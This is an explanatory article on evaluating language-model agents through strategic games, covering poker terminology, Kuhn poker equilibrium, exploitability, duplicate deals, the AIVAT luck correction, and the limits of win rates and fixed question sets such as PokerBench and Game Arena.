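# Strategic games as diagnostic tests for language-model agents

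## Judging an agent by its decisions in a game

Strategic games such as poker and chess can serve as diagnostic tests for language-model agents. An evaluator logs every decision the agent makes during a game and compares each one with a standard of good play computed from the rules. Counting wins or chips is more common. The method's vocabulary comes mostly from game theory and computer poker research.

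A language model is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to a task through a fixed interface that shows it a situation and carries out the action it chooses. *Instrumenting Failure* (Kingston, Singh and Blair, 2026) describes this interface as the prompts, the parser that reads an action out of the model's reply, and the set-up that runs the model. The harness is the interface plus any memory and any rules for retrying after an illegal move. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and the model working together. Strictly, then, changing the prompt creates a different agent even if the model stays the same.

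An evaluator can judge an agent by how the task ended or by what the agent did along the way. Outcome scores, such as win rate, chips won or number of tasks completed, measure how the task ended. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends the conversation by writing that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A decision trace is the logged record of a single decision. It holds what the agent saw, what it could have done, what it said and what it did, along with reference values computed from the game. In the poker traces of Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TriEx*, for instance, each entry contains the agent's observation, the legal actions, the action taken, the agent's own account of its reasoning, its current picture of each opponent, and figures such as an estimate of how often its hand would win. (Some writers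 use "trace" for the transcript of a whole attempt at a task. Here it always means one decision.)

Suppose a poker agent calls a large bet with a poor hand and wins because the opponent's hand is even worse. The agent's outcome score goes up. But an evaluator can use the trace to work out how often that hand would have beaten the hands the opponent was likely to hold, and may find that the chance of winning was far too small to justify the call. Kingston and colleagues criticize evaluations that report only task success because they give a sound decision and a lucky one the same score.

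### From contests to diagnostic tests

For decades, AI researchers built specialised programs to compete at games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which could evaluate 200 million positions a second, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov by 3.5 games to 2.5 in May 1997, according to IBM's *Deep Blue*. Twenty years later, Brown and Sandholm's (2017) poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands against four top professionals over 20 days and finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. Researchers have since turned to testing general language models, which were not built for any particular game. In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) list several such tests, including GTBench, with ten strategic tasks, and PokerBench, with 11,000 poker situations. They also had models from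 five companies compete at chess, poker and Werewolf, a conversational game of secret roles, and the models played 900,000 hands of poker. In *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, Lanctot (2026) covers ten games and argues for continuous testing, since the results of a benchmark run once become outdated as models and prompts change.

Most of this work still ranks models by their results. Wang and colleagues propose using games as "controlled diagnostic environments", where an evaluator can log decision traces and check them against objective reference values. Their experiments compare agents' explanations with their actions. Four features of games make it possible to log and check decisions this way.

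A game's fixed rules determine which actions are legal at each moment and how each outcome is scored, so two people with the same log will agree on whether a move was allowed and who won. In customer service or research, by contrast, disagreements about an agent's performance are often about what the task required.

The evaluator also knows the hidden facts. The agent cannot see its opponent's cards, but the program that dealt them can log them. If the agent states a probability that the opponent holds a king, the evaluator can check whether the opponent held one. In a real negotiation, the evaluator may never learn the lowest price the other side would have accepted.

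Situations in a game often repeat, or can be made to repeat, so different agents' decisions can be compared. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues shuffle the decks in advance and have two models play every sequence of 100 hands twice, swapping seats and cards the second time so that each faces the deals the other faced. Once the models choose different actions in a hand, they are no longer in the same situation. This matters less in very small games, where the same few decisions recur hundreds of times.

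Last, a computer can work out a standard of good play, called the reference policy, for each decision. Kingston and colleagues say they use games because this reference can be computed while the agent still faces real uncertainty from chance, hidden information and an opponent trying to beat it. The standard can be exact for a toy game, but it has to be approximate for a game as large as the version of poker that Libratus played, which has about 10<sup>161</sup> decision points by Brown and Sandholm's count.

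### Poker terms

Most of the examples come from poker and use a few of its terms. In heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em, each player gets two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the opponent. Before the deal, both players put in forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, so there is always something to win. The chips wagered so far form the pot. A player facing no bet may check (decline to wager) or bet. A player facing a bet may fold (give up the hand and the pot), call (match the bet) or raise (increase it). If nobody folds, the players show their cards at the end and the better hand wins.

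Poker players measure results in big blinds won per hundred hands (bb/100). Libratus won 14.7 bb/100 over 120,000 hands with a big blind of $100.

Bluffing is betting with a weak hand in the hope that a better one will fold. Whether to call a possible bluff depends on the pot odds, which compare the cost of calling with what the call can win. If the pot holds 100 chips and the opponent bets 50, the caller risks 50 to win 150, and so breaks even by winning 50 times in 200, or 25% of the time. Calling is better than folding if the chance of winning is above 25%, and folding is better if it is below that, even though a call would sometimes win.

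### Imperfect information and equilibrium

Chess is a perfect-information game because both players see the whole position, while poker is an imperfect-information game because players can't see everything relevant, such as the opponent's cards. A poker player must choose one way of acting for all the situations that differ only in the opponent's cards, since the player can't tell them apart. These situations form an information set, and a strategy specifies what the player does at each information set.

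In games with hidden information, Brown and Sandholm write, "the value of an action depends on the probability it is played." Opponents will call every bet from a poker player who always bluffs and fold to every bet from one who never does. Good strategies in these games are therefore often mixed, meaning that the player chooses among actions at random, with a set probability for each.

Rock-paper-scissors is enough to illustrate the remaining definitions. In this example, a win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a tie scores 0, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

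A best response is the action or strategy with the highest average score against a given opponent, or under a given belief about what the player cannot see. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with a win worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The best response is paper, which wins half the time, loses a quarter of the time, and averages 1/4 a round. Regret is the expected value that an action gives up compared with the best action available at that decision. Rock averages 0, so its regret is 1/4, and scissors averages −1/4, so its regret is 1/2. Because regret is averaged over everything the player could not know, scissors is still the worst decision even in a round where it happens to beat paper.

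An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each action a third of the time. Rock-paper-scissors is also zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees an average payoff of at least a fixed amount, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does.

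Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of that guarantee. It is the most that an opponent who knows the strategy can gain against it beyond the equilibrium value. The rock-heavy player has an exploitability of 1/4, and the equilibrium mix has an exploitability of zero. Equilibrium play is safe, but it is usually not the most profitable play against a weak opponent. Against the rock-heavy player, the equilibrium mix averages zero, while a player who noticed and exploited the habit would average 1/4.

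### Kuhn poker

The smallest useful poker game comes from Kuhn's *A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (1950), which cut the deck to three cards and still found bluffing in the solution. The cards here are a jack, a queen and a king, ranked from low to high. Each player puts in an ante (a forced bet) of one chip and draws one card, and the third card stays face down. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a bet, the second player folds or calls. After a check, the second player either checks, which ends the hand, or bets one chip, and then the first player folds or calls. There are no raises. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. With six possible deals and five possible betting sequences, there are thirty possible hands.

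Several decisions are obvious. A player should never call with a jack, which cannot win, or fold a king, which cannot lose. A player who folds a king to a bet loses the ante of 1 when a call would have won 2, a regret of 3 chips. The less obvious decisions are how often to bluff with the jack, how often to call with the queen, and whether the first player should bet with a king or check to invite a bet.

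Kuhn found every equilibrium. The second player has only one equilibrium strategy, while the first player has a family of them, indexed by a number α from 0 to 1/3. The table uses the notation of *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026), a study of poker programs that learn to exploit weak opponents.

| Decision | With J | With Q | With K |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player opens: probability of betting | α | 0 | 3α |
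| First player has checked and faces a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 + α | 1 |
| Second player after a check: probability of betting | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
| Second player facing a bet: probability of calling | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |

The value of the game to the first player is −1/18 of a chip per hand, a loss of about 5.6 chips in every hundred hands. The sum is easiest to follow at α = 0, where the first player always opens with a check:

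- With the jack, the first player always loses the ante, for an average of −1. A queen checks behind and wins at the showdown, and a king bets and the jack folds.
- With the queen, the average is −1/3. Against a king, which always bets, the first player calls a third of the time and loses 2, and otherwise folds and loses 1, which averages −4/3. Against a jack, which checks two times in three, the average is +2/3: the checked hands win 1 each, and on the bluffed ones the calls and folds cancel out.
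- With the king, the average is +7/6. A queen checks and loses 1. A jack loses 1 when it checks and 2 on the third of occasions when it bluffs.

The first player gets each card a third of the time, so their average result per hand is (−1 − 1/3 + 7/6) ÷ 3 = −1/18. Every other permitted α gives the same average. Kuhn attributed the first player's disadvantage to having to take the initiative. Since the game is zero-sum, the second player gains 1/18 per hand, and two equilibrium players who alternate seats break even in the long run.

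*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) observes that every equilibrium of this game involves mixed strategies, in which players choose some of their actions at random, and also solves the game for larger decks. A short argument makes the need for randomness plausible. If the second player always folded the queen to a bet, the first player would bluff with every jack. The second player would then do better to call with every queen, so the first player would stop bluffing and bet only kings, and folding the queen would be right again.

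### The queen facing a bet

In one of these decisions, the second player holds the queen and must choose whether to call the first player's bet. This decision shows how an evaluator computes a standard for something the agent cannot see.

Before the bet, the first player is equally likely to hold the jack or the king. The bet changes that, because an equilibrium first player bets the king three times as often as the jack. Take α = 1/3 and 600 hands in which the second player holds the queen. In about 300 of them the first player has the king, and bets every time. In the other 300 the first player has the jack, and bluffs in 100. The second player therefore faces 400 bets, of which 300 come from a king. By Bayes' rule, for any α above zero:

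P(K | bet) = (½ · 3α) ÷ (½ · 3α + ½ · α) = 3/4

The α cancels, so the probabilities are 3/4 for the king and 1/4 for the jack for every member of the family except α = 0, where the first player never opens with a bet and the rule gives no answer. These probabilities are the equilibrium posterior, meaning the probabilities of the opponent's hidden cards given the play so far, if the opponent plays the equilibrium. Kingston and colleagues log such a posterior at each decision, beside the agent's stated belief, meaning the probabilities it reports when asked.

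The pot holds three chips, the two antes and the bet, so a second player who calls puts in 1 chip for a chance to win 3. Calling breaks even if it wins 25% of the time, which is exactly the chance that the first player has the jack. Compared with folding, calling gains an average of (1/4 × 3) − (3/4 × 1) = 0 chips. Counted from the start of the hand, both choices lose 1 chip on average, because folding loses the ante and calling wins 2 chips a quarter of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time.

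Calling and folding with the queen therefore both have zero regret against an equilibrium opponent, but in equilibrium the second player must call exactly one time in three. This frequency makes the first player indifferent between checking and bluffing with a jack. Checking loses 1. Bluffing loses 2 against a king, which the second player holds half the time and always calls with. The other half of the time the second player holds a queen, and the bluff loses 2 when called a third of the time and wins 1 otherwise, for an average of zero. Bluffing therefore also loses 1 on average. If the second player called less often with the queen, the first player would do best to bluff with every jack, and if more often, never to bluff.

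Getting this frequency wrong increases a player's exploitability. If the second player always folds the queen to a bet but otherwise follows the equilibrium, the first player's best response is to bet every jack. This raises the jack's average from −1 to −1/2, a gain of 1/6 of a chip per hand overall. If the second player instead always calls with the queen, the best response is to stop bluffing and bet every king. This raises the king's average from 7/6 to 3/2, an overall gain of 1/9 of a chip per hand. An evaluator who measured only regret against an equilibrium opponent would miss both errors.

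A single trace of this decision could not reveal the fault either, since calling and folding are both part of equilibrium play. The habit can be seen only when the decision recurs. With α = 1/3, the second player faces a bet while holding the queen in two hands out of nine, or about 200 times in 900 hands. An agent that mixed correctly would call about 67 of those bets, give or take about seven, so an agent that never called would be easy to identify.

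Equilibrium is a standard for safe play, which can win much less than the best play even in a game as small as Kuhn poker. Murgoci and colleagues tested the Kuhn equilibrium against simple scripted opponents, including one that folds too much. The equilibrium strategy won about 0.14 chips per hand from that opponent, averaged over both seats. A best response would have won a full chip per hand, because it can bet every hand and collect the ante.

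## What win rates and benchmark scores leave out

Most published evaluations of poker-playing language models report either a win rate or the percentage of poker questions answered correctly. These numbers are easy to compare, but they depend on much besides the quality of an agent's decisions, and luck is the biggest problem for win rates.

### How many hands a win rate needs

Suppose a poker agent's results have a standard deviation of 10 big blinds a hand. The average result estimates the agent's true win rate. The typical error of that estimate, its standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of hands. After 5,000 hands it is 10 ÷ √5,000 ≈ 0.14 big blinds a hand, or about 14 big blinds per 100 hands. Strong professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), so after 5,000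 hands an evaluator could easily mistake such a player for a losing one.

Researchers usually treat a result as significant if it is at least two standard errors from zero. Detecting a poker agent's edge of 5 big blinds per 100 hands (5 bb/100) therefore requires a standard error of 2.5 bb/100, or 0.025 big blinds a hand. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds a hand, that takes (10 ÷ 0.025)² = 160,000 hands. Even then, an agent with a true edge of 5 bb/100 would pass only about half the time, because its measured edge is as likely to fall below 5 as above it. An 80% chance of detection takes about 320,000 hands.

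In some poker matches, the standard deviation is well above ten big blinds a hand. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) analyses a contest in which the poker program DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. DeepStack won 49 big blinds per 100 hands (bb/100), with a 95% confidence interval of ±22. That interval implies a standard deviation of about 24 big blinds a hand. With that much variation, it takes about 920,000 hands to detect an edge of 5 bb/100.

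Having language models play costs less than hiring professionals, but it can still be expensive. Provost and colleagues spent $1,915 and 636 hours of running time having GPT-5.4 play 5,000 hands at its highest reasoning setting. At that price, 160,000 hands would cost about $61,000. Evaluators therefore look for ways to remove luck from the results they already have.

### Duplicate deals

One way to separate skill from luck in poker is to deal the same cards twice and swap them between the players, as in the Game Arena matches. Suppose agent A holds two aces against B's two kings and wins 60 big blinds. In the replay, B holds the aces and wins 50. Over the two hands A is ahead by only 10, so most of the 60 came from the cards. Language-model agents suit this design because the evaluator can start the replay without any record of the first hand in their context.

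Replaying a deal with the cards swapped reduces variance more when agent A's two results offset each other more strongly. If each result has variance σ² and the correlation between them is ρ, their average has variance σ²(1 + ρ)/2. Swapping the cards tends to make ρ negative. At ρ = −0.5, the variance is half that of the average of two unrelated hands, so the evaluator needs half as many hands for the same precision.

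Duplicate deals still leave a lot of luck in the results. An agent may fold before the lucky card arrives, or happen to bluff at the right moment in one game and not in the other. In Game Arena, each model played 180,000 hands with mirrored deals, and the 95% intervals still ranged from about ±4 to ±12 big blinds per 100 hands.

A full table allows many more seating arrangements. In Vals AI's *Poker Agent* (2025), 17 models played 20,000 hands at ten-seat tables, in games of 100 hands. The model that finished first in one seating was eliminated early in another, and even with the seating fixed, a model's final chip count varied widely between shuffles. Vals AI therefore played each of ten shuffles with each of ten seatings in the first round.

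### AIVAT

The action-informed value assessment tool, or AIVAT, is a more powerful method from Burch and colleagues. The evaluator estimates how much each piece of luck was worth and takes it out of the agent's result. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, give a simple form of the calculation:

Y = X + Σ<sub>h</sub> [ Σ<sub>a</sub> p<sub>h</sub>(a) · v(h, a) − v(h, a*) ]

X is the number of chips the agent won in the hand, and Y is the corrected result. The outer sum runs over every random event h in the hand with known probabilities, such as the deal of a card. For each event, p<sub>h</sub>(a) is the probability of outcome a, v(h, a) is the estimated value of the agent's position after that outcome, and a* is the outcome that occurred. Each bracket is the average value of the position before the event minus its value afterwards. A lucky card makes the bracket negative and lowers Y,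 and an unlucky card does the opposite.

Poor estimates in v make individual results noisier but don't bias the average. Since outcome a occurs with probability p<sub>h</sub>(a), the second term in the bracket averages Σ<sub>a</sub> p<sub>h</sub>(a) · v(h, a) over many hands, which is the first term. Each bracket therefore averages zero whatever numbers v contains, so Y has the same long-run average as X.

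Kuhn poker is small enough to check this by hand. The example uses the first player at α = 0, who loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand, and corrects only for the luck of that player's own card. One set of estimates in the table is accurate, and the other reverses the order of the cards, with the jack worth 1, the queen 0 and the king −1.

| First player's card | Average result | Correction with accurate estimates | Correction with reversed estimates |
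|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1 | +17/18 | −1 |
| Queen | −1/3 | +5/18 | 0 |
| King | +7/6 | −11/9 | +1 |
| Average of the three | −1/18 | 0 | 0 |

Both corrections average zero, so neither changes the long-run result of −1/18. Accurate estimates reduce the variance of a single hand from about 1.39 to 0.56, so the evaluator needs about 60% fewer hands. Reversed estimates raise the variance to 3.50, so the evaluator needs two and a half times as many hands as with no correction.

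When the evaluator knows a player's strategy, as with some poker programs, the full method also corrects for that player's random choices and averages over all the private cards the player could have held. In a match between two language models, the evaluator usually knows neither player's action probabilities and can correct only for the cards.

For DeepStack's match against the professionals, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, equivalent to playing 44 times as many hands. The overall estimate hardly changed, from 49 to 48.6 bb/100, but its interval shrank from ±22 to ±4. Individual results changed more. DeepStack's raw result against one professional, Dmitry Lesnoy, was a loss of 8.7 bb/100, but the corrected figure was a win of 41.1 ± 13.8. According to *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (2026), researchers also used this family of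 techniques to evaluate Pluribus, a six-player poker program, and in several editions of the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

The method also works on language-model agents. Li and colleagues compared raw and corrected results for 15 agent set-ups over 71,439 hands and found that the correction reduced the variance by a median factor of 54. With that reduction, the 920,000 hands needed at a standard deviation of 24 big blinds would fall to about 17,000.

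Evaluators can still misuse AIVAT. They must fix the value estimates for a hand before the agents play it, because someone who adjusts the estimates afterwards can make a result look significant when it isn't. They also shouldn't keep checking an ordinary confidence interval and stop as soon as it looks favourable. When Li and colleagues simulated a leaderboard whose entrants did this, 61% of entrants with no real edge appeared to have one. They propose using a confidence sequence instead, a series of wider intervals that an evaluator can check after every hand without inflating the error rate.

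### Scores against a near-perfect opponent

Provost and colleagues built the GTO Wizard Benchmark around this correction. ("GTO" stands for "game theory optimal", poker players' name for equilibrium play.) The opponent is GTO Wizard AI, a program that approximates an equilibrium and beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 19.4 bb/100. In March 2026 they reported results for 14 language-model set-ups, each of which played 5,000 hands without a calculator or other tools. The table shows some of these results, along with those for four of the simple scripted players they ran for comparison.

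| Agent | Chips won (bb/100) | Luck-adjusted (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −85.7 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | −58.7 | −60.9 | 7.6 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 | 1.7 |
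| GPT-4 | −173.1 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Always checks or calls | −269.3 | −241.0 | 13.4 |
| Acts at random | −301.7 | −284.9 | 15.1 |
| Always goes all-in | −332.4 | −380.6 | 2.2 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished with more chips than they started with against GTO Wizard AI, one of the strongest poker programs in the world. But after the published adjustments for luck, GPT-5.4's win of 29 big blinds per 100 hands becomes a loss of 17.8. Averaging over all the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held reduces the win to 5.5. Subtracting another 9.6 for good cards and 13.8 for favourable random choices by the opponent produces the loss.

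Even after the correction, 5,000 hands are too few to rank the leading models. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differ by 1.8 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard error of nearly 5. The benchmark does clearly separate both models from GPT-4 and from breaking even.

The always-fold player gives up only the blinds, so it can't lose more than 75 bb/100, and here it lost 64.6. GPT-4o did about equally well (the paper gives its score as −60.9 in one place and −64.9 in another). GPT-4 would have lost over 70 bb/100 less by folding every hand. An agent at −60 might be folding nearly every hand, or it might be playing most of them and making mistakes that lose many chips. A developer would need to fix different things in each case, but can't tell from the score which case applies.

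Provost and colleagues read the reasons that GPT-5.3 gave for its actions and found that it had misread about 2% of its poker hands. Usually it mistook two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit, or the reverse, which matters because two cards of the same suit can more easily make a flush. In one case it held the queen of diamonds and the nine of spades but reasoned about "Q9s", the shorthand for a queen and nine of the same suit.

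Card notation may partly explain the suit errors. In all five that Provost and colleagues print, from GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5, the second card is a spade. The nine of spades is usually written "9s", and in poker shorthand "s" also means "suited". If that caused the confusion, writing the cards differently would improve the agent's results without changing the model. A developer couldn't learn this from the win rate. The win rate also misses a kind of strategic error, because GTO Wizard AI doesn't adapt to its opponents, so it never exploits an agent that chooses reasonable actions at the wrong frequencies.

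A later experiment shows how much the harness can contribute. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested newer models against the same opponent in April and May 2026. With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5.5 lost 13.2 bb/100 and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 17.0. The researchers then added a program, written with expert poker players, that classifies the cards and betting, retrieves advice for that situation and narrows the choice to a few reasonable actions. With this program, GPT-5.5 lost 5.7 bb/100.

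Without a language model, the rules always took the first action on the shortlist and lost 13.2 big blinds per 100 hands. GPT-5.5 alone got the same score by entirely different means. The two together did better, but the scores don't show why. The rules tell the model what cards it holds, give it strategic advice and remove its worst options, and any of these could account for the improvement. According to GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard*, every major language model has played GTO Wizard AI and none has won.

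### Scores against other models

Game Arena's poker leaderboard measures something else, since the models play each other. In each of the 45 pairings, two models played 20,000 hands in independent games of 100. Both saw the full history of the current game, including the cards the opponent had held in earlier hands, so that they could learn the opponent's habits. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report these results for the models of February 2026:

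| Model | bb/100 | 95% interval | Hands in which it chose to put in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | +46.6 | 40 to 54 | 96% |
| o3 | +29.7 | 22 to 38 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +27.1 | 15 to 39 | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +17.6 | 12 to 24 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +12.8 | 6 to 20 | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +5.5 | 0 to 12 | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −10.1 | −18 to −2 | 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −15.2 | −19 to −11 | 55% |
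| Grok 4.1 Fast | −19.2 | −27 to −10 | 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | −94.9 | −103 to −87 | 90% |

With this many hands, luck no longer explains the main differences, and GPT-5.2 is clearly first, with a winning record against every opponent. o3 and Grok 4 earned almost the same amount, but o3 won or drew eight of its nine pairings, counted by games won, while Grok 4 won only three. One of those three was against GPT-5 mini, which Grok 4 beat in 90% of games.

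A model can have a positive average win rate despite losing most of its pairings. For example, a model that won 120 bb/100 in each of three pairings and lost 20 bb/100 in each of the other six would average (3 × 120 − 6 × 20) ÷ 9 = 26.7 bb/100. These figures are invented, but the average is close to Grok 4's. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues attribute Grok 4's score to large margins in favourable pairings. Someone choosing an agent to face strong opponents would want to know that, but can't learn it from the leaderboard position.

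A model's win rate also depends on which models it plays against. Poker is zero-sum, and GPT-5 mini accounts for about two-thirds of the net losses in the table. Its presence adds about 10.5 bb/100 to the average opponent's score. Replacing it with a stronger player would change the other models' win rates even if they played as before.

Changing the opponent can reverse a ranking. Grok 4 finished 42 bb/100 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in Game Arena, but 30 bb/100 behind Gemini 3 Pro against GTO Wizard AI. Both gaps are too large to attribute to luck. The change of opponent may not fully explain the reversal, because the two evaluations also used different prompts and stack sizes, and Game Arena let the models learn about their opponents. Plausibly, Grok 4's aggression works on players who respond badly to it. When an opponent raised before the shared cards appeared, Grok 4 raised again 57% of the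 time, far more than any other model, while Gemini 3 Pro did so 6% of the time. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also think Grok 4 profited mainly from weaker opponents.

Such counts describe a playing style but are a poor guide to its quality. GPT-5.2 put chips into 96% of its hands and GPT-5 mini into about 90%, yet their win rates differed by 141 bb/100. Vals AI also found models with very different styles near the top of its rankings. To learn why one loose, aggressive player wins and another loses, an evaluator has to examine what each did with particular cards against particular bets.

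Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) describes the challenge of poker as "quantifying uncertainty". Game Arena's win rates do not measure that ability separately. An agent could win 27 big blinds per 100 hands by estimating its opponents' cards well, or by estimating them badly but betting so aggressively that weak opponents fold.

### Fixed question sets

A question set avoids the luck of the cards by giving every model the same decisions. *PokerBench* (Zhuang, Gupta and colleagues) contains 11,000 decisions from six-player hold'em, 1,000 from before the shared cards appear and 10,000 from afterwards. Each answer comes from computed equilibrium strategies. Action accuracy is the percentage of decisions on which a model chooses the right action, and a stricter score also requires the right bet size. GPT-4 reached an action accuracy of 65.5%, while Llama-3-8B, a small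 open model, reached 80.6% after further training on similar examples.

Someone training a poker model can run such a test after every round of training, which would be impractical with matches of 50,000 hands. To check the scores against actual play, Zhuang and colleagues took three versions of Llama-3-8B from different stages of training and had each pair play 50,000 hands. The higher-scoring version won every match, by 25 to 51 bb/100.

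A benchmark score depends heavily on which questions are chosen. Folding is the right answer to most poker decisions, so an agent that always folded would score close to 90% on a natural sample. Zhuang and colleagues therefore balanced the set so that folding, calling, checking, and betting or raising are each correct about a quarter of the time. Always folding no longer earns a high score, but the score is also no longer the share of decisions a model would get right in a real game.

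Scoring against a single correct answer is a deeper problem, because equilibrium strategies often choose between actions at random. Zhuang and colleagues kept only decisions in which the equilibrium strategy chooses one action more than 50% of the time, and treated that action as correct. In Kuhn poker, the second player's decision when facing a bet with the queen would qualify, with folding as the correct answer, because the equilibrium strategy folds two times in three. An agent that always folded the queen would score 100% on this question, although an opponent who knew its habit could exploit it by bluffing with every jack. An agent that folded at the equilibrium rate could not be exploited this way, but it would score only 67%.

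PokerBench's answer key gives one action per decision, even where equilibrium play mixes several. How much this distorts scores depends on how many of the keyed actions are chosen close to 50% of the time at equilibrium and how many close to 100%. Zhuang and colleagues give the clear example of a hand that should raise because it has made a very strong straight, and a single answer does no harm in that case. They argue that any near-equilibrium strategy must agree with their answers. That holds when equilibrium play almost always chooses the same action, but if it chooses the keyed action only 60% of the time, even a perfect equilibrium player would disagree with the key four times in ten.

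Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. In Kuhn poker, calling with the queen loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent compared with folding, while folding a king to a bet loses 3 chips compared with calling. If the answer key lists "fold" for the queen and "call" for the king, each departure counts as one wrong answer. PokerBench gives the correct action but not the expected value of the alternatives, so its users can't weight errors by the chips lost without solving the situations again.

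Zhuang and colleagues' best version of Llama scored higher than GPT-4 on the question set, then lost to it by 22 big blinds per 100 hands. They suggest that GPT-4 often made a kind of bet that equilibrium players rarely use, so Llama had seldom seen it in training. GPT-4 won every hand in which it made this bet. But the match lasted only 1,000 hands. With a standard deviation of 10 big blinds a hand, the standard error is about 32 big blinds per 100 hands, so GPT-4's win could easily have been luck.

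A Stanford course project asked whether the questions measure a single skill at all. Sattiraju, in *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, gave all 11,000 questions to seven models and analysed the answers with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In the basic model, the probability that model i answers question j correctly is

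P = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−a<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>)</sup>)

where θ<sub>i</sub> is the model's ability, b<sub>j</sub> is the question's difficulty, and a<sub>j</sub> describes how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A single θ for each model corresponds to the assumption behind a single accuracy score. Sattiraju then grouped the questions, for instance by the correct action, and gave each model a separate ability for each group.

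Estimating a separate ability for each correct action predicted Sattiraju's held-out answers much better than estimating a single ability. In the clearest case, Qwen2.5-7B had the highest estimated ability of any model on questions where calling was correct and the lowest on every other type, because it called almost indiscriminately. Its overall accuracy was 27%, close to the 25% that a model would get by calling every time. The overall score correctly ranks Qwen2.5-7B last, but only the breakdown by action shows that it called too often.

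The evidence for several distinct poker skills is weaker than the evidence for differences in habit. When Sattiraju let the software search for additional abilities without suggesting groups, the single-ability model predicted best. Beating that model was not hard, because it gave the held-back answers a geometric mean probability of about 41%, which is worse than a coin toss. In one check, random groups of the same sizes produced about half the improvement of the real ones. Seven language models are also very few for this kind of analysis.

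In Sattiraju's test, GPT-5 mini had the highest overall accuracy of the seven models, at 59.9%, but it finished last of ten in Game Arena by a wide margin. The tests cover different situations, since PokerBench describes six-player games and Game Arena has two players. Still, a reader who saw only the PokerBench scores would have had no reason to expect GPT-5 mini to finish last.

### The case for outcomes

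Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues favour outcomes because the rules of the game, rather than a judge, decide them. On open-ended tasks, people or other language models usually judge the answers, and they apply inconsistent standards and tend to prefer long or flattering replies. A win rate also reflects everything the agent did, including any skill that the evaluator didn't think to measure.

A score for individual decisions, by contrast, depends on which standard of good play the evaluator chooses. PokerBench's answers assume that all the players follow an equilibrium. If an opponent folds too often, an agent can win more chips by bluffing more than an equilibrium player would, but those extra bluffs would be errors under PokerBench's answers. In the Kuhn poker tests by Murgoci and colleagues, the best response to an opponent that folded too much earned about seven times as much as equilibrium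 play.

*Poker Arena*, a 2026 study of seven models, rated each model on nine aspects of play, such as bet sizing and use of table position. Claude Opus 4.6 won $15,730 in chips and finished first in 14 of 50 sessions, but ranked only fifth on the average of the nine ratings. It may have been lucky, it may have been good at something the nine ratings didn't measure, or the ratings may have rewarded habits that don't win chips.

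AIVAT adjusts win rates for luck using value estimates that often come from a computed strategy. Even if that strategy is poor, the corrections average zero, so they don't bias the win rate. Decision scores, however, depend on the standard used to judge each decision. If that standard overvalues folding, good calls will score too low however many hands the agent plays. When an agent has low decision scores but a high luck-adjusted win rate over many hands, the evaluator should check the standard before concluding that the agent plays badly.

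## Choosing the game and the standard of good play

The evaluator first chooses a game, which limits how strictly they can judge the agent's decisions. The standard of good play can be nearly exact in three-card poker but only approximate in full Texas hold'em. In some more complex games, the evaluator can check only whether the agent followed the rules.

The choice of game also affects which agents rank highest. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had models play chess, Gemini 3 Pro came first and GPT-5.2 fourth. In their poker matches, GPT-5.2 came first and Gemini 3 Pro eighth.

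### Small games with a computed equilibrium

The strictest standard is an equilibrium computed for the whole game. Kingston and colleagues use five games small enough for this. Kuhn poker has 12 information sets, and Leduc poker has 936 because it adds a second betting round and a shared card. Four-card Goofspiel has 162 information sets, and both players bid cards from their hands simultaneously to win prizes. One-die Liar's Dice has 24,576. Each player rolls a die in secret, and they take turns raising a claim about the two dice until one challenges it. Dark Hex on a 2 × 2 board has 134, and each player tries to connect two sides of the board without seeing the other's stones.

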